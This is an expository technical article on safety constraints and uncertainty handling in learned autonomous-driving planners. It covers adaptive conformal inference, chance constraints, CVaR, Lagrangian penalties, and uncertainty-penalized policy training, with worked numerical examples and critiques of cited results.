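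Even whole drives stop being exchangeable when conditions change, such as when the car moves to another city or a new planner makes other drivers react differently. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, weighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee if the builder can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. This is hard to estimate for situations that are rare in the calibration data.

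### Adjusting the threshold while driving

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the threshold as the car drives. At each step the method uses the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past errors as its threshold. After observing the true outcome, it applies the update

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise.

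With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the threshold rises from the 95% quantile of past errors to the 99.75% quantile. Each later success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0025, and 19 successes return it to 0.05. If a second miss immediately follows the first, $\alpha_t$ becomes negative and the threshold becomes infinite, so the method no longer rules out any outcome.

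The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $T$ steps the total change in $\alpha_t$ equals $\lambda$ times the sum of all the differences $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$. But $\alpha_t$ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because an infinite threshold prevents further misses and pushes it back up, while the opposite happens at the other end. As Cao and Bansal state the result,

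$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is $20/T$. At ten frames per second, it equals 1 after two seconds, so the bound guarantees nothing at that point. The error rate is at most 8.3% after one minute and 5.3% after ten minutes.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, without assuming exchangeability, but only for the average over time. A method would satisfy it by allowing every outcome in 19 frames out of 20 and giving a range too narrow to contain the actual outcome in the twentieth. The range can therefore still miss in the frame where the car commits to a merge. A larger $\lambda$ makes the threshold react faster but fluctuate more.

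The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. *ELLIPSE* rejects it for waypoint planning because the correct waypoints usually come from human annotators. This requirement is easier to meet for a world model that predicts the next observation, because the sensors record that observation one frame later. For a prediction three seconds ahead, the outcome is known only after 30 frames, and until then the car drives with a threshold based on older errors. Cao and Bansal use the one-frame version in a safety filter that becomes more cautious as the measured errors grow.

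## Turning a safety requirement into a limit on plans

A calibrated threshold describes how large a model's error may be. To determine which plans a car should reject, the builder must also decide how much risk a plan may carry. A requirement such as "at most a 1% chance of a collision" can be written as several different mathematical limits, which allow different plans.

### Expected cost

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]\le d$, gives little protection against rare, severe outcomes. Suppose that hard braking by the car behind costs 1 and a collision costs 100. One merge always forces the car behind to brake hard. A second merge has no effect on that car in 99% of cases and causes a collision in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the limit either allows both or rules out both. Discounting also reduces the weight of later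 harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a collision after ten seconds counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

### Chance constraints and the union bound

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during the plan:

$$P(E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_H) \le \delta .$$

Here $E_t$ is the event that the car overlaps another vehicle at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the limit. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends this form for cars because wheel slip and position errors are easier to describe with probabilities than with fixed bounds.

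This probability is hard to compute, since the events at different steps depend on one another. Many planners therefore use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_H) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(E_t).$$

If the collision probabilities of the individual steps add up to at most 1%, the collision probability of the whole plan is also at most 1%. With 20 steps and equal shares, the limit for each step is 1%/20 = 0.05%. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) also divides the limit equally among obstacles. For a total limit $\delta$, $m$ obstacles and $H$ steps, it allows each obstacle a collision probability of $\delta/(mH)$ at each step, which is 0.01% with five nearby vehicles.

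The union bound is conservative because it can count the same collision many times. Suppose the van closes the gap in 0.2% of possible futures, and the merging car would then overlap it for eight steps in a row. Each of those steps has a collision probability of 0.2%, so the sum is 1.6% and the planner rejects a plan whose true collision probability is 0.2%. If collisions at the 20 steps were independent, the bound would be almost exact, with a true probability of 0.995% against a limit of 1%. Shorter time steps make the overcounting worse, and *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) points out that a planner may then find no acceptable path even when one exists. Longer steps can undercount the risk. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes that the sum ignores collisions between the checked positions, which are 2 metres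 apart at a closing speed of 20 metres per second if the planner checks ten times a second.

A planner can reduce the waste by dividing the 1% unequally. Suppose the car has a risk of 0.3% in each of the two steps when it passes close to the van, and 0.02% in each of the other 18. The total is 0.96%, which meets the limit, but equal shares would rule the plan out. This method is called risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) illustrates it with a racing car that takes risks mainly in the places where cutting close gains the most time. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018), the planner starts from a fixed division and moves unused risk to the positions that exceed their share.

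Sampling avoids the union bound. The planner draws many complete rollouts and counts those with a collision, as in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), so each rollout counts at most once. But small limits require many samples. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, a planner needs about 300 rollouts without a collision, and for a limit of 0.001% it needs about 300,000.

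Other planners use only the mean and variance of the predicted gap. This avoids assuming a particular distribution but requires much larger margins. To keep the risk at one step below 0.05%, Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound of this type, requires a margin of 44.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.28 metres, the margin is 12.5 metres instead of 0.9. *RADIUS* (2023), a planner tested in driving simulations, avoids such bounds for this reason and computes an upper estimate of the collision risk directly.

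A chance constraint also does not distinguish a scrape from a high-speed crash, and the crash rate it allows depends on the length of the plan. A car with a true risk of 1% in every two-second stretch would crash about once every 200 seconds, so a real limit has to be far lower than the 1% used here. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) addresses the dependence on plan length by setting the permitted risk as a function of driving time and spreading it over the drive.

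### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a continuous cost $C$, a limit on it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big] \le d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes exceed. In the example with equal expected costs, the merge that always causes hard braking has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 5\%$. For the merge with the occasional collision, the worst 5% consists of one part collision and four parts harmless outcomes, so its CVaR is 20. A CVaR limit therefore distinguishes two merges that look equal on average.

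The limit also implies a chance constraint, because if the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes is at most $d$, no more than 5% of outcomes can have a cost above $d$. However, that 5% can still include a very bad outcome if milder ones keep the average down. And because the distribution comes from the world model, the worst 5% won't include the van closing the gap if the model never predicts it.

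### The worst plausible model

The last form guards against errors in the model itself. If $P_k$ is the collision probability according to model $k$ of an ensemble, the worst-case limit is

$$\max_k P_k(\text{collision}) \le \delta .$$

Suppose five models each predict the probability of a collision for a fast merge and a slow one. Their predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.5% for the fast merge, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6% for the slow one.

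| A 1% limit on | Fast plan | Slow plan | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five models | 1.0% | 0.5% | Both |
| Mean of the worst two models | 2.35% | 0.6% | Slow only |
| Worst model | 4.5% | 0.6% | Slow only |

The first row covers both an expected-cost limit and a chance constraint, because expected cost equals collision probability when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. CVaR over outcomes adds nothing here, because it equals that probability divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the two plans have CVaRs of 0.2 and 0.1, and a limit of 0.2 is equivalent to the 1% limit. CVaR becomes useful when the planner applies it to the models instead, as in the second row, which averages the worst 40% of them. The union bound isn't needed, because the five figures already refer to whole plans.

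Four of the five models rate the fast plan safer than the slow one. If the fifth is mistaken, the worst-case limit makes the car miss a good merge, but if it is the only one whose training data contained a van like this, the limit may prevent a crash. The models' estimates aren't enough to tell which is true. Adding models to the ensemble can only raise the maximum, so training fifty models instead of five makes the limit stricter even if $\delta$ stays the same. The limit also fails when all the models share an error. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) uses a worst-case rule to rank plans rather than exclude them.

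### Penalties, multipliers and hard constraints

Once a builder has chosen a limit, the planner needs a way to enforce it. The simplest is a fixed penalty, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. Suppose the cost is the worst model's collision probability, and the fast merge earns a reward of 10 and the slow one 8. Their scores are $10 - 0.045\lambda$ and $8 - 0.006\lambda$, so the planner chooses the slow merge only if $\lambda$ is above about 51. If the builder raises the reward for progress and the gap between the two rewards grows from 2 to 4, the required $\lambda$ doubles to about 103. The builder has to find $\lambda$ by trial and error, and the planner violates the limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the extra penalty.

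With a Lagrange multiplier, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ itself after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the policy's measured or estimated cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The builder now chooses $d$, which has a direct meaning, instead of $\lambda$. But the rule raises $\lambda$ only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so violations during training are part of how it works. The final policy meets the limit on average, and may exceed it at one difficult junction while staying well below it elsewhere. The multiplier also normally stops changing when training ends, so it cannot respond to new traffic.

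Multipliers often oscillate as well. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute this to inaccurate cost estimates early in training, which push the policy and the multiplier in wrong directions at the same time. They use an augmented Lagrangian, an older technique from constrained optimization that adds a quadratic term. If $e$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the ordinary penalty is $\lambda e$ and the augmented one is

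$$\frac{\max(0,\ \lambda + \rho e)^2 - \lambda^2}{2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the quadratic term. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, a plan that exceeds the limit by 0.5 receives a penalty of 2.25 instead of 1.0. A plan that stays 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of only 0.2 instead of 1.0. The policy therefore gains little from extra caution once it meets the limit, and loses more for each further step over it. Cheng and colleagues claim that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their argument sets the two penalties equal at the optimal multiplier. When $\lambda$ is positive, the formulas agree only for actions whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit.

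A hard constraint removes every plan whose predicted risk exceeds a limit, however high its reward. The builder sets this limit directly and doesn't have to decide how much extra risk a given amount of progress is worth. A plan that meets the constraint can still exceed the limit in reality if the prediction is wrong. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated left turns across dense traffic at a junction without signals. A car counted as frozen if it ran out of time without making enough progress, and a violation was a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

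| Method | Reached the goal | Frozen | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 67.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% |
| Hard limit on a learned, linear cost estimate | 63.3% | 0.6% | 36.1% |
| Switch to a recovery policy above a risk threshold | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |

The hard limit brought no measurable benefit over having no limit. The difference in violations was small, and results for both varied widely between runs. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the hard limit's inaccurate linear estimate. The multiplier reduced violations by about a third. Switching to a recovery policy reduced them by more than half, but nearly half of the cars froze.

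The methods also differ when no plan meets the 1% risk limit, for example because a lorry has cut in. A planner that uses a penalty or a multiplier still returns the plan with the best score, without marking it as unacceptable. A planner with a hard constraint returns no plan, so the builder must specify a fallback. One option is to choose the plan with the lowest predicted risk. Another is to relax the goal, as *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests, for instance by letting the car miss its exit. This helps if there is time to stop or drive on, but not when the lorry is already in the lane.

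### Inflating the predicted cost

Every limit so far depends on a cost that the model predicts. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, known as CAP, correct that cost before comparing it with the limit. They start from the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (c_t + \gamma\beta u_t)\Big],$$

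where $u_t$ is an upper limit on the model's error at step $t$ and $\beta$ reflects how strongly such an error can change future costs. If a policy meets the limit with the inflated cost on the right, it also meets it in reality.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, $u$ follows from the number of times each action has been tried in each state. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, 100 trials of an action give $u = 0.89$, and reducing $u$ to 0.1 takes about 7,900 trials of every action in every state. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no policy may satisfy such a strict limit. In practice they use a rougher measure of uncertainty $u$, multiply it by an adjustable factor $\kappa$, and require the sum of $c_t + \kappa u_t$ to stay below the limit $C$. After each episode they apply

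$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - C)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the cost that the policy really incurred and $\alpha$ is a step size.

For example, suppose the limit is 1, the predicted cost is 0.6, the total uncertainty is 2 and $\kappa = 0.1$. The inflated cost is 0.8, so the planner accepts the plan. If the episode's actual cost is 1.5 and $\alpha = 0.4$, $\kappa$ rises to 0.3. The same plan then has an inflated cost of 1.2, so the planner rejects it. The rule looks like the update of a Lagrange multiplier, but $\kappa$ corrects the cost estimate, while $\lambda$ sets how much reward the policy will give up to reduce the cost.

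The 2021 experiments used small tasks without traffic. On an 8-by-8 grid, CAP had no violations in 100 simulations, while every fixed value of $\kappa$ led to some. In the second task, which used a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. A method with a Lagrange multiplier reached about the same return but broke the limit in 108 of 1,000 episodes.

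The third task, a racing game with images as input, was much harder. The limit was zero, so the car should never skid, and CAP broke it in about 93 of 200 training episodes. With the multiplier method, the car broke it in 101 of the first 200 episodes and none of the next 800, but by then it was scoring worse than a car driven at random, whereas CAP's car learned to drive. CAP's planner repeatedly samples action sequences and keeps the best ones that meet the limit. If too few do, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, so it always produces a plan.

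CAP's correction depends on real violations, which a builder can accept in a game but not on a public road. A limit of zero also prevents $\kappa$ from falling, because $J_c - C$ cannot be negative. In the robot task, $u$ was the largest spread that any single model predicted, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, although the bound concerns errors in the model. In the racing game, Ma and colleagues used the disagreement between models, which fits the bound better.

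### CVaR with a latent diffusion model

Chu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving*, combine CVaR with planning in a latent space. An encoder compresses camera images into codes. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, proposes several candidate codes, and a value network selects the best one. A world model then generates imagined trajectories on which the policy trains. Two further networks predict the mean $Q_c$ and the variance $V_c$ of the total future cost. The method treats this cost as normally distributed, which gives

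$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_c + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor before the square root is 2.06 for $\alpha = 5\%$ and 2.67 for $\alpha = 1\%$. Training keeps this value below a limit by what the paper describes as an augmented Lagrangian method, although it gives no formula for it.

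The normal distribution makes the calculation fast but fits collision costs poorly. For the merge that costs 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the formula gives 21.5, close to the true 20. At $\alpha = 1\%$ it gives 27.5, while the true value is 100. The estimate is therefore far too low when a builder chooses a smaller $\alpha$ for more caution. The variance also describes only the spread of costs that the networks predict, so this CVaR doesn't account for errors in the world model.

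In specially designed CARLA scenarios, the method had a driving score of 91.2 and a collision figure of 0.4, compared with 91.7 and 0.6 for Dreamer, a latent world-model method without safety constraints. On other CARLA maps, the method scored 95.3 and Dreamer 87.4, with collision figures of 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The method's score on these maps fell to 78.9 without the safety mechanisms and to 80.5 without the diffusion model. On an indoor course of cones and boxes, its failure rate was 3%, compared with 7% for Dreamer and 4% for another latent method with safety constraints. These rates rose to 5%, 10% and 8% when students walked through the course at 3 metres per second.

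These results should be treated with caution. The paper's text gives a driving score of 92.2, but its table gives 91.2. The text also calls this score the highest, although Dreamer's is higher. The paper defines its infraction score as a product of factors below 1, so the score cannot exceed 1, but it reports values up to 1.8. The comparison removes all the safety mechanisms at once, so it doesn't show how much CVaR contributed.

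Two methods from 2026 develop parts of this design. Cheng and colleagues combine an augmented Lagrangian with a policy that generates actions by diffusion, for general control tasks and without CVaR. Li and colleagues' driving method has no diffusion model, but it combines CVaR with an ensemble of five value networks that each predict 32 quantiles of the return. It chooses actions by the average of the worst quarter of these quantiles. The spread of this average across the networks serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, which the 2024 design omits.

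### Why a cautious car can freeze

A car can meet almost any collision limit by never entering a junction. Penalties for uncertainty can cause this behaviour if they treat epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty alike. Suppose a merge earns a reward of 3, waiting earns 0, and the planner subtracts the total predicted variance from the reward. In dense traffic, other drivers may or may not yield, so the aleatoric variance is high, say 4, while the epistemic variance is only 0.1. The merge scores 3 − 4.1 = −1.1, so the car waits, and it keeps waiting as long as the traffic is this unpredictable. More training data could reduce only the epistemic variance, so the merge would still score at most −1.

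Reducing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose traffic behind the tractor with the wide load moves steadily, with an aleatoric variance of 1, but the models have hardly any data and the epistemic variance is 2. The total of 3 is lower than in ordinary traffic, so any single weight low enough to let the car merge in ordinary traffic also lets it merge here, where its models are least reliable. Separate weights of 0.5 for aleatoric and 3 for epistemic variance give a score of 0.7 in ordinary traffic, where the car merges, and −3.5 behind the tractor, where it waits.

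Li and colleagues tested a safety filter that limits how quickly the car may approach another vehicle. When the filter was equally strict at all times, the car froze in 88% of dense left turns with one version of the filter and in 84% with another. When the filter relaxed at low uncertainty and tightened at high uncertainty, the rates fell to 6% and 4%. For the first version, violations rose from 3.4% to 7.9% of all attempts, but most cars under the fixed filter had hardly moved. Among the attempts that did not freeze, violations fell from 29% to 8%. The freezing came partly from training, because a car that stands still gets no experience of crossing.

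This filter responds to the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It tightens the limit only when that sum exceeds the 95th percentile, so the unpredictability of ordinary traffic counts as normal and doesn't freeze the car. The method still cannot distinguish an unusually chaotic junction from an unfamiliar one. CVaR alone can also cause freezing. When Li and colleagues averaged over much less than the worst quarter of outcomes, the car treated normal situations as dangerous and stopped.

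Measuring epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately makes it possible to set a separate limit on each. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by how much an ensemble's CVaR estimates differ, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the worst predicted returns. MUARL likewise has two constraints.

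Aleatoric uncertainty still matters for safety, since the van driver may not yield. But variance is a poor measure of that danger, because it also rises when a distant driver may speed up or slow down without affecting the merge. A chance constraint or a CVaR limit within each model counts only the outcomes that do harm. A worst-case limit across the models can then handle epistemic uncertainty, as in the example with five models. In ordinary traffic, the models all predict that most merges are safe enough, so the car can merge.

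## Training a policy to stay where its model is reliable

A planner can apply the limits described so far just before the car carries out a plan. A policy that doesn't use the world model while driving has no rollout to check at that point, so its training has to keep it away from situations the model predicts badly. In 2019, Henaff and colleagues proposed doing this with MPUR (model-predictive policy learning with uncertainty regularization), which adds the world model's uncertainty to the cost the policy learns to minimize.

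### Learning the traffic model

Cameras on a 30-storey building recorded six lanes and an on-ramp of Interstate 80 for three 15-minute periods. The recordings, part of a dataset called NGSIM, contain 5,596 vehicle trajectories, or about 2 million steps from one state to the next. Henaff and colleagues used 80% of the trajectories for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They calculated each driver's acceleration and steering from successive positions.

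The world model $f$ receives the last 20 states, the car's action $a_t$ and a latent variable $z_t$. This variable stands for whatever the past and the action do not determine, such as whether the driver ahead is about to brake. During training, a second network $q$ looks at the true next state and outputs a distribution for $z_t$. The two networks together minimize

$$\|s_{t+1}-f(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)\|^2+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s_{1:t},s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

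The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the output of $q$ departs from a fixed normal distribution $p(z)$. In a rollout the next state is unknown, so the model samples $z_t$ from $p(z)$, and different samples give different futures. A deterministic version without $z_t$ predicts images that become increasingly blurred.

### Keeping the car's own actions out of the latent variable

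The next state also shows the effect of the car's own action. If a recorded driver steers left, the network $q$ can encode the car's leftward movement in $z_t$, and the model can then predict the next image well without using the steering input. Its error on recordings would be low, but it would be useless for training a policy, because in a rollout with random draws of $z_t$, the predicted car would drift left or right whatever the policy did.

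Henaff and colleagues prevent this with a technique they call z-dropout. At randomly chosen training steps, they replace the value from $q$ with a random draw from $p(z)$. The draw contains no information about the next state, so at those steps the model can reduce its error only by using the action.

In a separate experiment with a model trained using z-dropout, a policy succeeded in 72.1% of attempts when its training rollouts used random draws of $z_t$, but in only 30.8% when they used values that $q$ had inferred from the recorded future. For a model trained without z-dropout, the figures were 63.6% and 19.2%, so the technique reduces the problem but does not remove it.

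### Adding uncertainty to the cost

To train the policy, the method starts from a recorded sequence of states. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two alternate for $T$ steps. The weights of the world model stay fixed, while the policy's weights $\psi$ change to minimize

$$\min_\psi\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\,\big].$$

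Here $\hat s$ is a predicted state, $C$ is the driving cost and $U$ is the uncertainty cost. The driving cost is the proximity to other vehicles plus 0.2 times the overlap with lane markings. Every operation in the rollout is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in an early action would affect the cost many steps later.

The uncertainty cost comes from Monte Carlo dropout. It adds up the variances of all the model's outputs over $K$ runs:

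$$U(\hat s_{t+1})=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}_{k}\big(f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)_j\big).$$

All $K$ runs use the same $z_t$, so their outputs differ only because of the model's weights. The penalty therefore targets epistemic uncertainty and does not discourage the policy from driving near people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Uncertainty also grows during any rollout. Henaff and colleagues therefore take each predicted state's uncertainty, subtract the model's average uncertainty on training data after the same number of steps, divide by the standard deviation, and set negative results to zero. This penalizes a predicted state only if its uncertainty is above that average.

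The driving cost also needed a correction. A faster car needs more distance to keep its proximity cost low, so a policy can reduce the cost by slowing down. Without the correction, some policies drove far too slowly and sped up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that caused this.

### What the penalty changed

The policies drove in the replayed traffic described earlier, which does not react to the tested car. An attempt succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

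| Training method | World model | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPUR | With $z$ and z-dropout | 74.8% | 171.2 m |
| MPUR | With $z$, no z-dropout | 71.8% | 166.8 m |
| MPUR | Deterministic | 69.1% | 162.4 m |
| Driving cost only | With $z$ | 0% | 17.1 m |
| Driving cost only | Deterministic | 0% | 11.9 m |
| Imitation over whole rollouts | Deterministic | 63.7% | 157.4 m |
| Imitation over whole rollouts | With $z$ | 4.6% | 70.0 m |
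| One-step imitation | None | 7.3% | 73.8 m |
| No action | None | 16.2% | 87.3 m |

The deterministic model gives the cleanest comparison because its two policies differ only in whether they were trained with the penalty, which raised the success rate from 0% to 69.1%. Predicting several futures added much less, and z-dropout added 3 percentage points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

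Much of MPUR's advantage over one-step imitation may come from training over long rollouts rather than from the uncertainty penalty. "Imitation over whole rollouts" uses the world model without a driving cost or an uncertainty cost, and trains the policy to stay close to the recorded trajectory for many steps. With the deterministic model it reached 63.7%, compared with 7.3% for one-step imitation. The penalty was still essential for a policy that minimizes its own driving cost, which a builder needs in order to improve on the recorded drivers or give the car a different goal. Rollout imitation fell to 4.6% with the other model, probably for the reason described above, since it takes $z_t$ from $q$.

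The best policy still failed in a quarter of attempts, although the recorded drivers completed the same stretch without a collision. UMBRELLA later reused the model and the data for planning while driving.

### Why the weight is hard to choose

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much driving cost the policy accepts to reduce uncertainty. In the comparison of predicted costs given earlier, the unpenalized policy had a cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 1081.2, while the penalized one had 0.13 and 0.4. The penalized policy has the lower total when

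$$0.13+0.4\lambda<0.05+1081.2\lambda,$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ above about 0.00007. MPUR used 0.5, almost 7,000 times as much.

This calculation compares only two finished policies, whereas training searches through all the policies the network can represent, so a weight that ranks these two correctly may still be too small. Suppose a third policy has a predicted cost of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 100, and crashes as often as the unpenalized one. At $\lambda=0.0001$ its total is 0.07, lower than the penalized policy's 0.13, so training would select it. The weight must exceed 0.0007 to rule it out. If a fourth policy, also bad, has a predicted cost of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 3, the weight must exceed 0.0115. The bad policies that determine the necessary weight are those just outside the familiar region, and a builder does not know their predicted costs and uncertainties in advance.

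The scale of $U$ adds to the difficulty. One unit is one standard deviation of the uncertainty on the training data, so retraining the world model changes the effect of a given $\lambda$. The same weight also applies in every state, although the uncertainty estimate may be accurate on an open motorway and poor on a slip road. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses $\lambda$ to control how strongly a driving policy follows guidance during training, and argues that one constant value cannot suit all states and stages of training. This objection applies equally to an uncertainty penalty.

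### Cutting imagined rollouts short

Another approach leaves the cost unchanged and limits how long the policy trains on the model's predictions. Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. Their policy steered a car past three stationary vehicles and two moving pedestrians, while a conventional controller set the speed. The policy learned by trial and error in the simulator, using the standard soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, and also trained on short rollouts from an ensemble of five world models.

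The reason for keeping rollouts short is a bound from an earlier method, MBPO. If $\epsilon_M$ is the model's error in one step and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the policies that collected the data, then after some simplification

$$\text{real return}\ \ge\ \text{imagined return}-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_M}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

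for rollouts of $k$ steps, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. Longer rollouts shrink the first term in the brackets, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but they increase the second, because model errors add up. One more step improves the bound only while $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_M$. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, the best length is 23 steps if the model error is half of $\epsilon_\pi$, 4 steps if it is 90%, and zero if the two are equal. The bound is useful mainly for showing this trade-off. With both errors near 0.1, the amount subtracted is several times the highest return the car could earn.

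Wu and colleagues do not calculate the best length from the bound. They use a simple linear rule,

$$k^*=k_{\text{base}}-\omega\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ensemble's predictions. With $k_{\text{base}}=6$ and $\omega=10$, for instance, a variance of 0.1 allows five steps and a variance of 0.5 only one. The ensemble's formula also includes aleatoric variance, but the paper fixes this at a constant, so only disagreement between the models changes the length.

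The method reached plain SAC's final reward with a 42.8% gain in learning efficiency, based on the number of training episodes. When Wu and colleagues fixed the rollout length instead, only one-step rollouts did better than plain SAC, and performance fell as rollouts got longer. The rollout length permitted from each episode's starting state rose during training to at most six steps, or 0.3 seconds if each step lasts as long as one of the car's control commands.

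Truncation made training faster, but in the driving tests the finished policy performed only about as well as plain SAC. The rule also sets a rollout's length from its first state, so it can detect an unfamiliar start, which is when disagreement is most informative according to Berger and colleagues. It does not react if a rollout starts in a familiar state and later moves outside the data.

Longer rollouts hurt Wu and colleagues' method but helped MPUR considerably. Wu and colleagues store imagined states alongside real ones, with no penalty for uncertain predictions, and train their model to predict only one step ahead. MPUR penalizes uncertainty at every step and trains its model on 20-step sequences. These differences could explain the opposite results, although the tasks were also different.

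### Penalizing uncertain rewards

A policy can also exploit errors in a learned reward. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, train a reward network on nuPlan recordings so that the trajectories people drove score higher than sampled alternatives. In states unlike the recordings, such a network may give a high reward to a dangerous plan. They therefore run it ten times with dropout and use

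$$r_t=\sum_{j=1}^{80}\big(\tilde r_{t+j}-\lambda\tilde u_{t+j}\big),\qquad \lambda=1.5,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the mean predicted reward, $\tilde u$ is its uncertainty, and the 80 steps cover eight seconds. The uncertainty includes a constant aleatoric part of 1 per step, which lowers the score of every plan by 120 and does not affect their order. Apart from this constant, a plan with a total reward of 12 and a total variance of 4 scores 6, while a plan with a reward of 10 and a variance of 1 scores 8.5.

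The policy outputs a whole eight-second trajectory. During training, a sampler generates up to 230,000 alternatives for the same state, a value network estimates the return of each, and the policy learns to imitate the best one. Zeng and colleagues chose this combination because reinforcement learning alone gave gradients too weak to train such a large network. When they tried a standard algorithm on the same network, training did not converge.

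On nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, the planner had a closed-loop score of 0.81 out of 1. PLUTO, a strong imitation planner with a rule-based safety check, scored 0.84, and an imitation-trained network with the same structure as the policy scored 0.36. The planner avoided at-fault collisions in 94% of scenes, compared with 93% for PLUTO and 54% for the imitation network.

These results show little about the uncertainty penalty, because the planner also contains a post-optimizer that corrects each trajectory using explicit rules, and no experiment removes the penalty alone. On the validation scenes, the score was 0.46 without the post-optimizer and 0.84 with it. The post-optimizer took 2.6 seconds per plan, compared with 56 milliseconds for the policy network, although according to the paper, faster code should reduce this time. Because other road users follow recorded movements during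 training, the penalty covers errors in the reward but not errors in predicting how other drivers respond.

### Giving the policy enlarged vehicles

Park (2024), in *Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Iterative Reward Prediction in Reinforcement Learning*, puts uncertainty into the description of the scene. During training, the method predicts future rewards by moving the car along its planned trajectory and the other vehicles along their predicted ones, replanning at each predicted step. It also calculates how the uncertainty about each position grows:

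$$\Sigma_{\tau+1}=F\,\Sigma_\tau F^{\top}+Q.$$

This is the prediction step of a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a vehicle's state, $F$ describes its motion and $Q$ is the noise added at each step. The method turns the covariance into an ellipse and adds it to the vehicle's rectangle. The policy's training then uses the enlarged shape as input and to check for collisions.

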